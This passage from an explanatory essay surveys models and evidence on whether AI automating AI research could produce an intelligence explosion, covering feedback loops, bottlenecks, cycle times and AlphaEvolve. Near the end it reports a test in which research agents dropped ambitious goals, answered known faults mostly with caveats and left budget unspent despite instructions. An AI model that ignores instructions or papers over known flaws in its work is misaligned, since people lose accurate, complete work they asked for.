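Davidson and Thomas Houlden then asked how dramatic the acceleration would be if AI did take over all the research. Their simulation for Forethought begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It holds computing power fixed, and three parameters drive the results:

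| Parameter | Range | Middle value | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Surveys of researchers and estimates of specific gains |
| Returns to research | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Past research effort and efficiency, adjusted for experiments and for smarter AI |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 factors of ten | About 10 | Comparison with human learning, plus guesswork |

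The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 because researchers duplicate work and have to share the chips for experiments. In a survey, five researchers expected AI progress as a whole to become between 2 and 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so an average of 5 implies a tenfold speed-up of software. When the researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average was almost three times as high. The survey is very small, and the gap between the two averages shows how uncertain such judgements are.

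The distance to the limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become about ten thousand times more efficient before it matched human learning. The rest of the range comes from possible gains beyond that, such as better data than any person gets, and they call this part a massive uncertainty.

The program draws a value for each parameter at random, runs the loop, and repeats this many times. The draws are log-uniform, which means, for example, that an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The returns fall steadily as software improves and reach zero at the limit. The results came out as probabilities:

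| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least ten years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

A year of progress here means the yearly gain that chips and software together have brought in recent years, which is about a tenfold increase in training computation once better algorithms are counted. Three years of progress is a thousandfold gain. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden do not expect thirty years of progress in one year, which would need thirty tenfold gains or a wholly new approach to AI. Their forecast is therefore far slower than the days or seconds that Yudkowsky allowed for.

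At the middle values, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. By their estimate, recent software progress is one doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up gives one every eleven days. Ten factors of ten make about 33 doublings. If the returns fall evenly from 1.2 to zero over those doublings, they drop below one a sixth of the way through, after five to six doublings. Progress therefore accelerates for about two months and then begins to slow, though it remains very fast for some time. A prediction of several years of progress in one year can come true without a long period of self-sustaining acceleration.

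Assuming fixed computing power makes the forecast cautious, since companies would probably keep buying chips. Leaving out any pause for people to understand a new system, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk makes it less cautious. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which developers use some of the gains to shorten training runs, and another in which automation arrives gradually, and the broad conclusion held in both. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

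### Chips and revenue

If the software loop is too weak to sustain acceleration alone, other loops might make up the difference. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes loops through software, chip technology and chip production. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and the machines it controls build more chips. The loop then supplies its own computing power.

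In a companion piece, Forethought put the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50%, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Davidson found that each doubling of total spending on chip research has halved the cost of computing between five and seven times, although he thinks this may be somewhat too high. Chip production avoids most of the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, because a second factory can be built to an existing design.

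The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest, since new chips and factories take years. Because the loops' gains add up, AI progress as a whole is more likely to accelerate than any one loop. But if the software loop falls just short of the threshold, acceleration would depend on the slower loops, and people would have years of warning.

Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek added revenue to these loops in their 2026 model, since higher output can pay for more research. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity, defined as growth to infinity at a finite date, within six years. The 5% share is surprisingly small, but a little automation across the rest of the economy has a large effect when software research contributes most of the acceleration.

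They also found that this outcome can occur even if only people can do some tasks, as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. GovAI notes that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest. The model therefore shows that an explosion is possible with partial automation, but its date depends on trends that may not last and on customers continuing to pay for AI quickly enough to finance the next round.

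### Who holds the view in 2026

The GovAI paper's 22 authors include Davidson, Eth and Korinek, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern AI. Together they make weaker claims than some of them do separately. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say an intelligence explosion could happen but give no probability. They argue for preparing now as much because of the stakes as because of the likelihood.

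If the returns measured in three fields of AI research held after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months. The calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double their output, but duplicated work should push λ below one. If λ were one and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. An error in the ratio itself would change the forecast much more.

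Davidson goes further, estimating with Houlden that there is about a 60% chance software progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump, at least for a while. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by a group of forecasters in 2025, is towards the faster end of their range. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's middle forecast.

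At the companies, the boldest forecasts are about automation. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the GovAI authors, put the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, a view he says he reached reluctantly. He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor. A system could meet that definition even if each successor took longer to build than the last. The following month, he and Marina Favaro set out much of Anthropic's evidence in *When AI builds itself*. That evidence also concerns the share of research that AI can do, and it includes Claude's weakness in choosing goals.

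According to Lermen (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another GovAI author, similarly expects a fully automated research system made up of many agents by 2028. Lermen advises reading such statements with the companies' commercial position in mind. The companies know the most about their own systems, but they also gain when investors believe those systems will soon improve themselves.

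Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar divide in their interviews with 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company staff may have seen evidence that academics have not, or people who find the idea convincing may be more likely to work there. Interviews cannot separate the two explanations.

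## The view that rising difficulty and scarce inputs will slow the loop

Most sceptics accept that AI already helps with AI research, and some accept that it could one day do all of it, but they doubt that the loop gain would exceed one. Forethought's middle estimate of the returns to research is only 1.2, so even a modest drag could push a loop below the threshold. Sceptics say this drag could come from improvements getting harder to find, copies of one model repeating each other's work, and research needing chips, money and real-world data as well as thought.

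### Easy ideas run out, and copies repeat each other

Outside AI, steady progress has usually taken more and more research, according to studies of industries from farming to semiconductors cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, expected the same of research on intelligence and called the effect a "complexity brake". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, sees the same effect in language models. He estimates that the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty of refining a model after its initial training. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more research money.

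Not all economists agree that ideas get harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Fort and co-authors, who used more than four decades of data on American firms and found that the firms were getting at least as many ideas per research dollar as before. This weakens the claim that rising difficulty is a general law. But the study covers business research of every kind, so ideas could still be getting harder to find in AI research.

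Research teams can also duplicate each other's work, and two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. The exponent λ in the Jones equation allows for this, but it stays constant however many researchers there are. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds a constant λ implausible. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Today's tools therefore limit how much research effort the factory can use at once.

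AI research has similar limits. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but they don't shorten any single run, because many of its steps have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers also need a million useful tasks, and they have to learn from one another's results. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise the limit on how much research can usefully be done in parallel, and in Trammell's model the outcome depends on how fast that limit rises. If it keeps up with research effort, whether an explosion happens still depends on whether λ/β > 1. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

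Copies of one model may be especially likely to duplicate each other's work. Lambert expects similar agents to propose similar solutions, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expects them to converge on the same tasks. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam looked at experiments in which teams of agents worked on hard problems and concluded that the gains from larger teams were logarithmic or weaker, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of progress or less. Suppose one agent makes one unit of progress a month and every tenfold increase adds one more unit. A million agents then make seven units, and two million make 7.3, only 4% more. At that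 point λ is about 0.06, and with β at 0.5 the loop gain is about 0.12.

The experiments measured how well teams solve a hard problem. Naam accepts that more agents can solve many separate problems faster, and a large part of AI research may consist of separate problems. Automated researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's code and logs. Trammell expects this easier coordination to bring a large one-time jump, and he thinks developers could eventually train agents to differ from one another more than human colleagues do. He still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion, and he mainly doubts the forecasts of when it will happen.

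Around 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. Naam replies that the number of agents does not show how much the additional ones contributed. To help answer this, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time and seeing when extra agents stop adding much.

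### The scarcest input sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 90 are work that AI can do and 10 are spent waiting for training runs. If AI does its part 100 times faster, the 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only 10 times faster. Computer designers call this limit Amdahl's law. Garicano gives a medical example in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, where he says that AI can invent any number of cancer drugs, but each still has to go through years of clinical trials.

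The example also shows how a loop can weaken. At the start, making AI 1% faster speeds up the project by 0.9%. After the hundredfold speed-up, another 1% speeds it up by only 0.08%, because waiting now takes up nearly all the time. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the loop gain falls from 1.08 to 0.1. It drops below one once AI is just 1.8 times faster at its part.

How much this matters depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. Inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as with gas and electric heating. They are complements if each needs the other, like left and right shoes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula that covers both cases. If *K* is the computing power for experiments and *L* is the thinking that people and AI do, research effort is

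*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1−γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

The weight γ reflects how much computing power counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of thinking to computing power by σ%. The table gives the result when both inputs have equal weight and start at one, and thinking then grows a hundredfold on the same chips:

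| σ | Relationship | Research effort | Limit with unlimited thinking | Gain from a further 1% of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Substitutes | 30 times | None | 0.91% |
| 1 | Borderline | 10 times | None | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.98 times | 2 times | 0.01% |
| 0 | Perfect complements | No change | No change | 0% |

The same formula describes the 100-day project, with σ at 0.5 and γ at 0.1. Forethought's simulations set σ at one. When σ is below one, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however capable or numerous the AI researchers become. Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate σ was inconclusive.

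The best reply is that companies can reorganise their work when an input becomes scarce. If plentiful AI labour redesigned the experiments in the example so that they took one day instead of ten, the project would take 1.9 days and be about 53 times faster than at the start. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, explains that thinking could replace some testing only if the results of different ideas follow a pattern, which would let a good researcher rule out many ideas without testing them. Past AI research has found some patterns, such as the predictable effect of making models larger, but nobody knows how far they extend.

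Some experiments are also getting cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) reports an Epoch AI finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a set of difficult science questions at about $0.30 a question, and by mid-2026 a newer OpenAI model did about as well for $0.0004 a question. Lower prices help most with experiments that run finished models, and less with those that train new ones.

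Training compute may be harder to replace with better algorithms, because some algorithms work well only at large scale. Economists usually assume that ability depends on algorithmic efficiency *A* multiplied by training compute *T*. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative in which ability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. Better algorithms then help only until *A* reaches *T*, after which ability stays at *T*² until the company gets more chips. They point out that researchers may have developed algorithms that need large scale because they expected their computing power to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work at small scale.

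### The apple-picking model

In the models so far, an improvement is an improvement, whoever finds it. Two METR researchers, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, separate the improvements that AI agents can find from those that only people can. They compare research to picking apples with a robot that works cheaply and quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

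*h* e^(−*px*−*qy*) + (1−*h*) e^(−*px*),

where *h* is the share within the robot's reach, *x* is spending on people and *y* is spending on agents. People find the remaining apples at rate *p*, and agents find those within reach at rate *q*.

In the model, each generation of agents can find only a fixed set of improvements, while people can in principle find all of them. Neither can aim at the most promising branches, and a new discovery doesn't bring other improvements within reach. Thinking is the only input, so the model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments.

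Suppose agents can reach 60% of the possible improvements, and each $10,000 spent on them finds about 5% of the reachable improvements that remain. The same money spent on people finds about 1% of all the improvements that remain. Agents are the better choice at first. Spending about $360,000 on them finds half of all the improvements, which would take about $690,000 with people alone. After that point, additional money finds more if it is spent on people. A company that spent $900,000 on agents alone would find no more than people would have found for the same sum, and 40% of the improvements would remain unfound however much more it spent on agents.

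The agents therefore bring a one-time jump. Once they have finished, each $10,000 of human work still finds 1% of what remains. In most other models, better AI permanently raises the pace. A second run of the same agent also adds much less than the first, so even if one agent matches a person's week of work, two agents don't match two people's. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to jump when a more capable model arrives and then stall again, although frequent releases would make the overall trend look smooth.

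Their evidence came from agents available in early 2026. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had an agent try about 700 changes to the training code for a small language model. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by 11%, mostly by adjusting existing settings. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, AI systems contributed improvements of around 1% each. Muon, a training method that people developed in the same contest, cut the time by 21%, and the makers of several very large models later adopted it. Salvaggio describes a test from the summer of 2026 in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers. The agents could build the experimental set-ups but failed to choose good hypotheses or to start again when an approach clearly wasn't working.

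The stall lasts only if the agents' reach stays the same. In a second version of the model, the improvements found so far raise the reach of the next generation, and the loop sustains itself if enough improvements lie just above the current limit. Suppose reach grows by 10 points, which opens up 8% of all improvements, and each 1% raises the next generation's reach by 1.5 points. The next increase is 12 points, and the loop speeds up. If the same 10 points opened up only 5% of the improvements, the next increase would be 7.5 points and the loop would fade. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how many improvements lie at each height.

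The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's reach is rising fast. He notes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and had solved a Millennium Prize problem by 2026. In fields where a computer can check the answers, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years, and he argues that AI research is one of those fields. Cunningham and Shetty partly agree. They think agents do well where they can test ideas cheaply, such as improving the instructions around a finished model, but they expect the initial training of large models to be harder because finding out whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive.

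### Naam's argument

In September 2026 Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, combined several of these points into one case against a runaway loop. Its main premises are these:

1. AI does well on benchmarks but needs help with real AI research. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding results had suggested.
2. A great deal more AI activity brings only a little more useful work. OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.
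3. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI as well.
4. AI progress shows no sign of a runaway acceleration.
5. Improvements get harder to find, and complete automation would not change that.

Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He presents this as a tentative reading of current data and adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

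If nothing else had changed, the second premise would imply that 1% more AI activity yields only about 0.1% more experiments. The reason for this low yield matters more than its size. If the agents were waiting for people to assign and check their work, automating those jobs would remove the obstacle, but a shortage of chips would remain after full automation. We can't tell from the token count which explanation is right, and many of the extra tokens may have gone to work other than experiments.

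The fourth premise now looks wrong for at least one company. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate, published in November, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Even without METR's estimate, a lack of visible acceleration would be weak evidence against an accelerating loop, because a loop just above the threshold speeds up very slowly at first.

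People on both sides accept that difficulty rises, but the fifth premise supports the conclusion only if it rises faster than AI's research ability. The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Naam cites for his estimate, found that the loop fell short of the strength it needed by less than a factor of two, using a productivity figure they considered too generous.

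### Chips, power, money and real-world data

Computing power can also run short because companies can't keep buying more of it. A research budget of $100 billion that tripled every year would reach $8.1 trillion after four years, about a quarter of the yearly output of the United States. Cunningham and colleagues cite such limits as one of the best arguments against acceleration, along with shortages of power and capital. They also mention local opposition, which led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

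The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, argues that money is already the problem. He says customers' spending on AI has levelled off far below what would justify the industry's costs, and he sees a risk of a crash followed by deep cuts in development. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year, so a plateau would be a recent change. They also note that investors, rather than customers, pay for most of the spending. The supply of chips therefore depends on investors' expectations, which can change much faster than the technology.

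The usual reply is the revenue loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips. A single company can benefit from this loop before AI visibly affects the wider economy, but the loop would weaken if customers' spending plateaued.

Money may not solve a shortage of data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that running large clusters of chips, coordinating research projects and choosing good experiments are skills that people learn from experience and rarely write down. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings before they could start training, and their first attempt would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI laboratories, says a lack of experts is already holding the work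 back. One of his projects needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the number of good ones is limited.

Tom Davidson expects the market to find ways around the shortage of inputs. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and much more efficient learning is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that self-driving cars have needed. AI that learned nearly as efficiently would need far fewer recordings and experts. But someone would first have to discover how to build it, and Reed thinks automated researchers will be worst at finding such new approaches. He expects the resulting delays to lengthen the transition by several years.

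## The view that acceleration will be real but limited

Some researchers accept that the loop gain could rise above one but doubt that an explosion like the one Good described would follow. They expect AI to speed up its own development, but with limits on how fast the acceleration can be, how long it can last or which abilities it can reach. A loop could reach only one of these limits, so it might be fast but short-lived, or long-lived but confined to a few kinds of work.

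### Every trip around the loop takes time

The economic models treat improvement as a continuous flow, in which a gain in efficiency immediately produces more research. Real loops move in rounds, because a company has to find an improvement, test it, train a new system with it and deploy that system before the improvement can help find the next one. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they stand 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps too short for most listeners to notice. The steps in AI development can last months or years.

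In Ord's model, ability rises by some amount at the end of each round, and the rounds can differ in length. He calls the length of a round its generation time, which is the loop's cycle time. He proves that ability reaches infinity on a finite date if, and only if, an endless series of rounds meets two conditions:

- The lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time.
- The improvements add up to more than any finite amount.

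Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so ability stays finite after any finite number of rounds. Reaching infinite ability by some date would therefore require infinitely many rounds before then, which is possible only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length, like that of the doubling times described earlier, has no upper limit.

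Larger improvements can't make up for this. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds have exactly those lengths, and each round multiplies ability by 2 raised to the power of the current ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it is a number with more than 600 digits. Yet it stays finite on every later date. A loop can also reach infinity after growing slowly for decades. In another example, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/*n* to ability. These rounds add up to about 101 years, when ability becomes infinite, but after fifty years it is still only about 70.

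Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model reaches infinity because each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI systems take over the work of speeding them up. After the first doubling, the AI systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the model gives infinitely fast computers after four years. Ord notes that real chip progress has needed more labour and capital at every stage, so he treats the model as instructive but impractical.

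If every round took two years however fast the AI systems thought, perhaps because a new chip factory takes that long to build, the same four years would bring two doublings. Making each improvement larger than the last would speed up growth, but ability would still be finite on every date. Suppose that ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current value. With six-month rounds, ability grows faster than any exponential, reaching 2 after the first round, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passing three million after two and a half years. The continuous version of this rule, by contrast, reaches infinity in the time of a single round.

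In practice, rounds of improvement would probably get shorter for a while and then level off. If no round in Solomonoff's model could take less than a month, the first five would take 46.5 months, and computers would be 64 times faster by the date when their speed becomes infinite in the original model. Growth would then be exponential, with speed doubling every month, or increasing about 4,000-fold a year.

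Ord thinks some lower limit is very likely. Improving AI involves many loops of very different lengths. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving the initial training of a model takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that kept rewriting its own supporting software, with no change to the model inside it, would soon have little left to improve. Ord expects training runs to reach a minimum length too, so the series of 60, 20 and 7 days described earlier could not continue forever. This is an engineering judgement that the theorem doesn't settle, and nobody knows how short the minimum is.

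He sketches a path with four phases. At first, ability grows exponentially at a rate set by the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off. The ceiling could be the limit of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and it could lie far below the limits of intelligence.

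Someone who saw only the second phase could easily mistake it for the start of growth that will reach infinity. Suppose a measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month. After a year the measure would be about 310 times its starting value. In the standard economic equation, growth that speeds up like this always reaches infinity at a finite date, but this series never does. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes a particular equation. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

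### How delay limits compounding

The theorem concerns an endless series of rounds, but cycle time also limits how quickly a loop can accelerate from one year to the next. In Burtsev's model, each trip around the loop multiplies a small lead by the loop gain. With a gain of 1.2 and six-month rounds, a lead can make two trips a year, so it grows at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44-fold per year.

Adding research effort can bring the lead's growth closer to this ceiling but not above it. In the earlier calculation, with β at 0.5 and efficiency doubling every six months, the lead grew by about 10% a year. If research moved ten times as fast, the lead would grow by about 33% a year, and if it moved a hundred times as fast, by about 43%, just under the ceiling of 44%. Cutting the cycle time to three months would do more, because the lead could then grow up to 2.07-fold a year.

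The limit applies to compounding, so AI can still improve quickly. A company whose research moves ten times as fast still makes ten times as much progress. But in Burtsev's equation the same rule applies to the pace of progress, which rises about 1.2-fold per round, or 1.44-fold a year, once research is fast compared with the cycle time. After ten years at that rate, progress would be about 38 times as fast as at the start. Without any delay, the formula for the same loop gave infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years.

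The figure of 1.44 depends on the assumed gain as much as on the delay. With a gain of 3 and the same six-month rounds, the ceiling would be ninefold a year. Burtsev chose six months as a plausible delay without measuring it, and much of the work on agents aims to shorten it. He also expects that other limits, such as the difficulty of dividing research among many workers, could take effect before the delay does.

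### When a loop uses up its opportunities

A loop that compounds quickly may not do so for long. Burtsev's model includes a limit on how far any one approach to building AI can go. Research gets harder in inverse proportion to the room left for progress, so difficulty doubles when half the room is gone and rises tenfold when nine tenths is gone. The gain from AI's help stays finite while the difficulty grows without bound as the limit approaches, so the reproduction number, his version of the loop gain, must fall below one before the limit.

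The reproduction number can rise before it falls. In his simulations, the share of AI's contributions that survive testing and reach the next system starts at a half and increases as AI becomes more capable. In one scenario, the reproduction number starts at 0.75 and peaks at about 1.06 when AI has used up a fifth of the available room. It drops below one again when three tenths are gone, so the loop amplifies improvements only briefly and slightly.

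Burtsev follows five such scenarios to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence, and then to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far stronger. He places AGI halfway to the limit and ASI four fifths of the way there. With no feedback from AI, he sets the arrival of AGI at 24 years, to match surveys in which the experts' median estimate was around 2050.

| Highest reproduction number | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
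|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

He chose these values to show different kinds of behaviour, not as forecasts. The 2050 baseline also rests on surveys in a field where forecasters have often underestimated the pace of progress. The comparison between the rows is more useful than any date. The loop that barely crosses the threshold falls back below it long before AGI arrives, but it still cuts the wait for AGI nearly in half because its lead remains after the amplification stops. A loop that never reaches the threshold still brings ASI forward by about 22 years. The strongest loop goes from AGI to ASI in less than six months, although it has the same final limit as the others.

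The limit in the model applies to one approach, and a new type of model or training method could raise it. That would create more room for improvement and immediately raise the reproduction number, so a loop that had faded could start amplifying again. Progress might then come in several bursts, each ending when researchers had used up what the latest breakthrough made possible.

### AlphaEvolve and growth spurts

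AI can also run out of opportunities in one part of a system while other parts still have plenty. This causes the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI improves only one of two processes that training needs. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency *A* follows from

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

The elasticity of *A* with respect to *A*₂ is the share of all computation that the second process uses. If AI can improve only that process and the two processes start out using equal amounts of computation, the elasticity is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 once AI has made the second process ten times more efficient, and to 0.01 at a hundred times. The path through AI weakens in the same proportion, and the spurt ends. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most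 twice as fast.

AlphaEvolve, the algorithm-finding system mentioned earlier, shows that a large speedup in one part of a process can produce a much smaller speedup in the whole. Google's Gemini language models propose computer programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and the system builds new proposals from the best ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini performs constantly. This made that piece of code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a real improvement loop, because Gemini models helped speed up the training of Gemini models.

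We can also use the two figures to estimate how much more training time this route could save. Code that runs 1.23 times as fast needs about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of total training time, the code originally took up only about 5% of it. Another 23% speed-up of the same code would save about 0.8%, and an infinitely fast version would save about 5% in total. The elasticity of overall training speed with respect to this code is therefore about 0.05, far too low to sustain a loop unless the system can move on to other parts of training.

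Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve also sped up the code for another common step in language models by as much as 32.5%, found a scheduling method that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and proposed a simpler circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Optimizing this kind of model code had taken experts weeks, and AlphaEvolve reduced it to days of automated experiments. The saving in experts' time may matter more than the 1% cut in training time, because it makes it practical to improve hundreds of smaller components that nobody had time for. A long series of short bursts of improvement in different components could look much like steady acceleration, as long as new components with room to improve kept turning up.

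Google had not published a larger saving for Gemini by mid-2026. Google Cloud's account of AlphaEvolve, updated that July, repeated the figures of 23% and 1%. Google Cloud's customers have reported bigger gains. It says the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of its own models. The contrast fits the idea of ceilings, because Google's engineers had probably already removed most of the waste from their training code. If so, the largest gains go to companies whose systems are far from the state of the art, and those gains contribute little to the loop at the leading laboratories.

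### Narrow and broad ability

A loop could pass all of these tests and still change less than people expect, because it needs only the abilities that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to find better algorithms from the broad ability to produce economic value. Only the narrow ability feeds back into the loop, so if it is strong enough, algorithmic efficiency accelerates whether or not AI gets better at running a business or treating patients.

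Broad ability accelerates only if efficiency gains keep improving it at a sufficient rate. In the simple loop with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the total elasticity was 1.1, so efficiency growth sped up. Suppose that each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the effect of further gains on broad ability by 0.2%. This could happen if broad ability depended on data that better algorithms could not supply. The total elasticity for broad ability is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so its growth slows down while efficiency growth speeds up.

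Whether a field accelerates may depend in practice on how easily people can check its work. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to reach software, games, mathematics and some chemistry, so famous mathematical problems could be solved while progress in messier fields stays slow. The Navier–Stokes solution by OpenAI's agents is already an example in mathematics.

Ord points out that some measures of AI can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite once its reliability on those tasks reaches 100%. He adds that a measure such as METR's task length could go to infinity while AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Unlimited efficiency might also not help much in fields where results can't be scored automatically, since many recent gains have come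 from training on tasks with automatic scoring.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously, and measuring it is the first item on their research agenda. But they argue that most tests of AI research ability use tasks with a clear measure of success, and so provide little evidence about work that includes choosing the question.

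Their evidence includes the summer 2026 test of agents on questions from unpublished papers. R&D World reports that the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra as a check, and that they had six days, a $3,000 budget for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

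The agents' records show where the work went wrong, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day. Their own AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent, despite instructions to use it.

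Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the test, acknowledge that they are known for one side of the debate, and their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just committed to an idea too early. The result also depends on the software that kept the agents organised, so better software could improve it without a better model. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models and better software.

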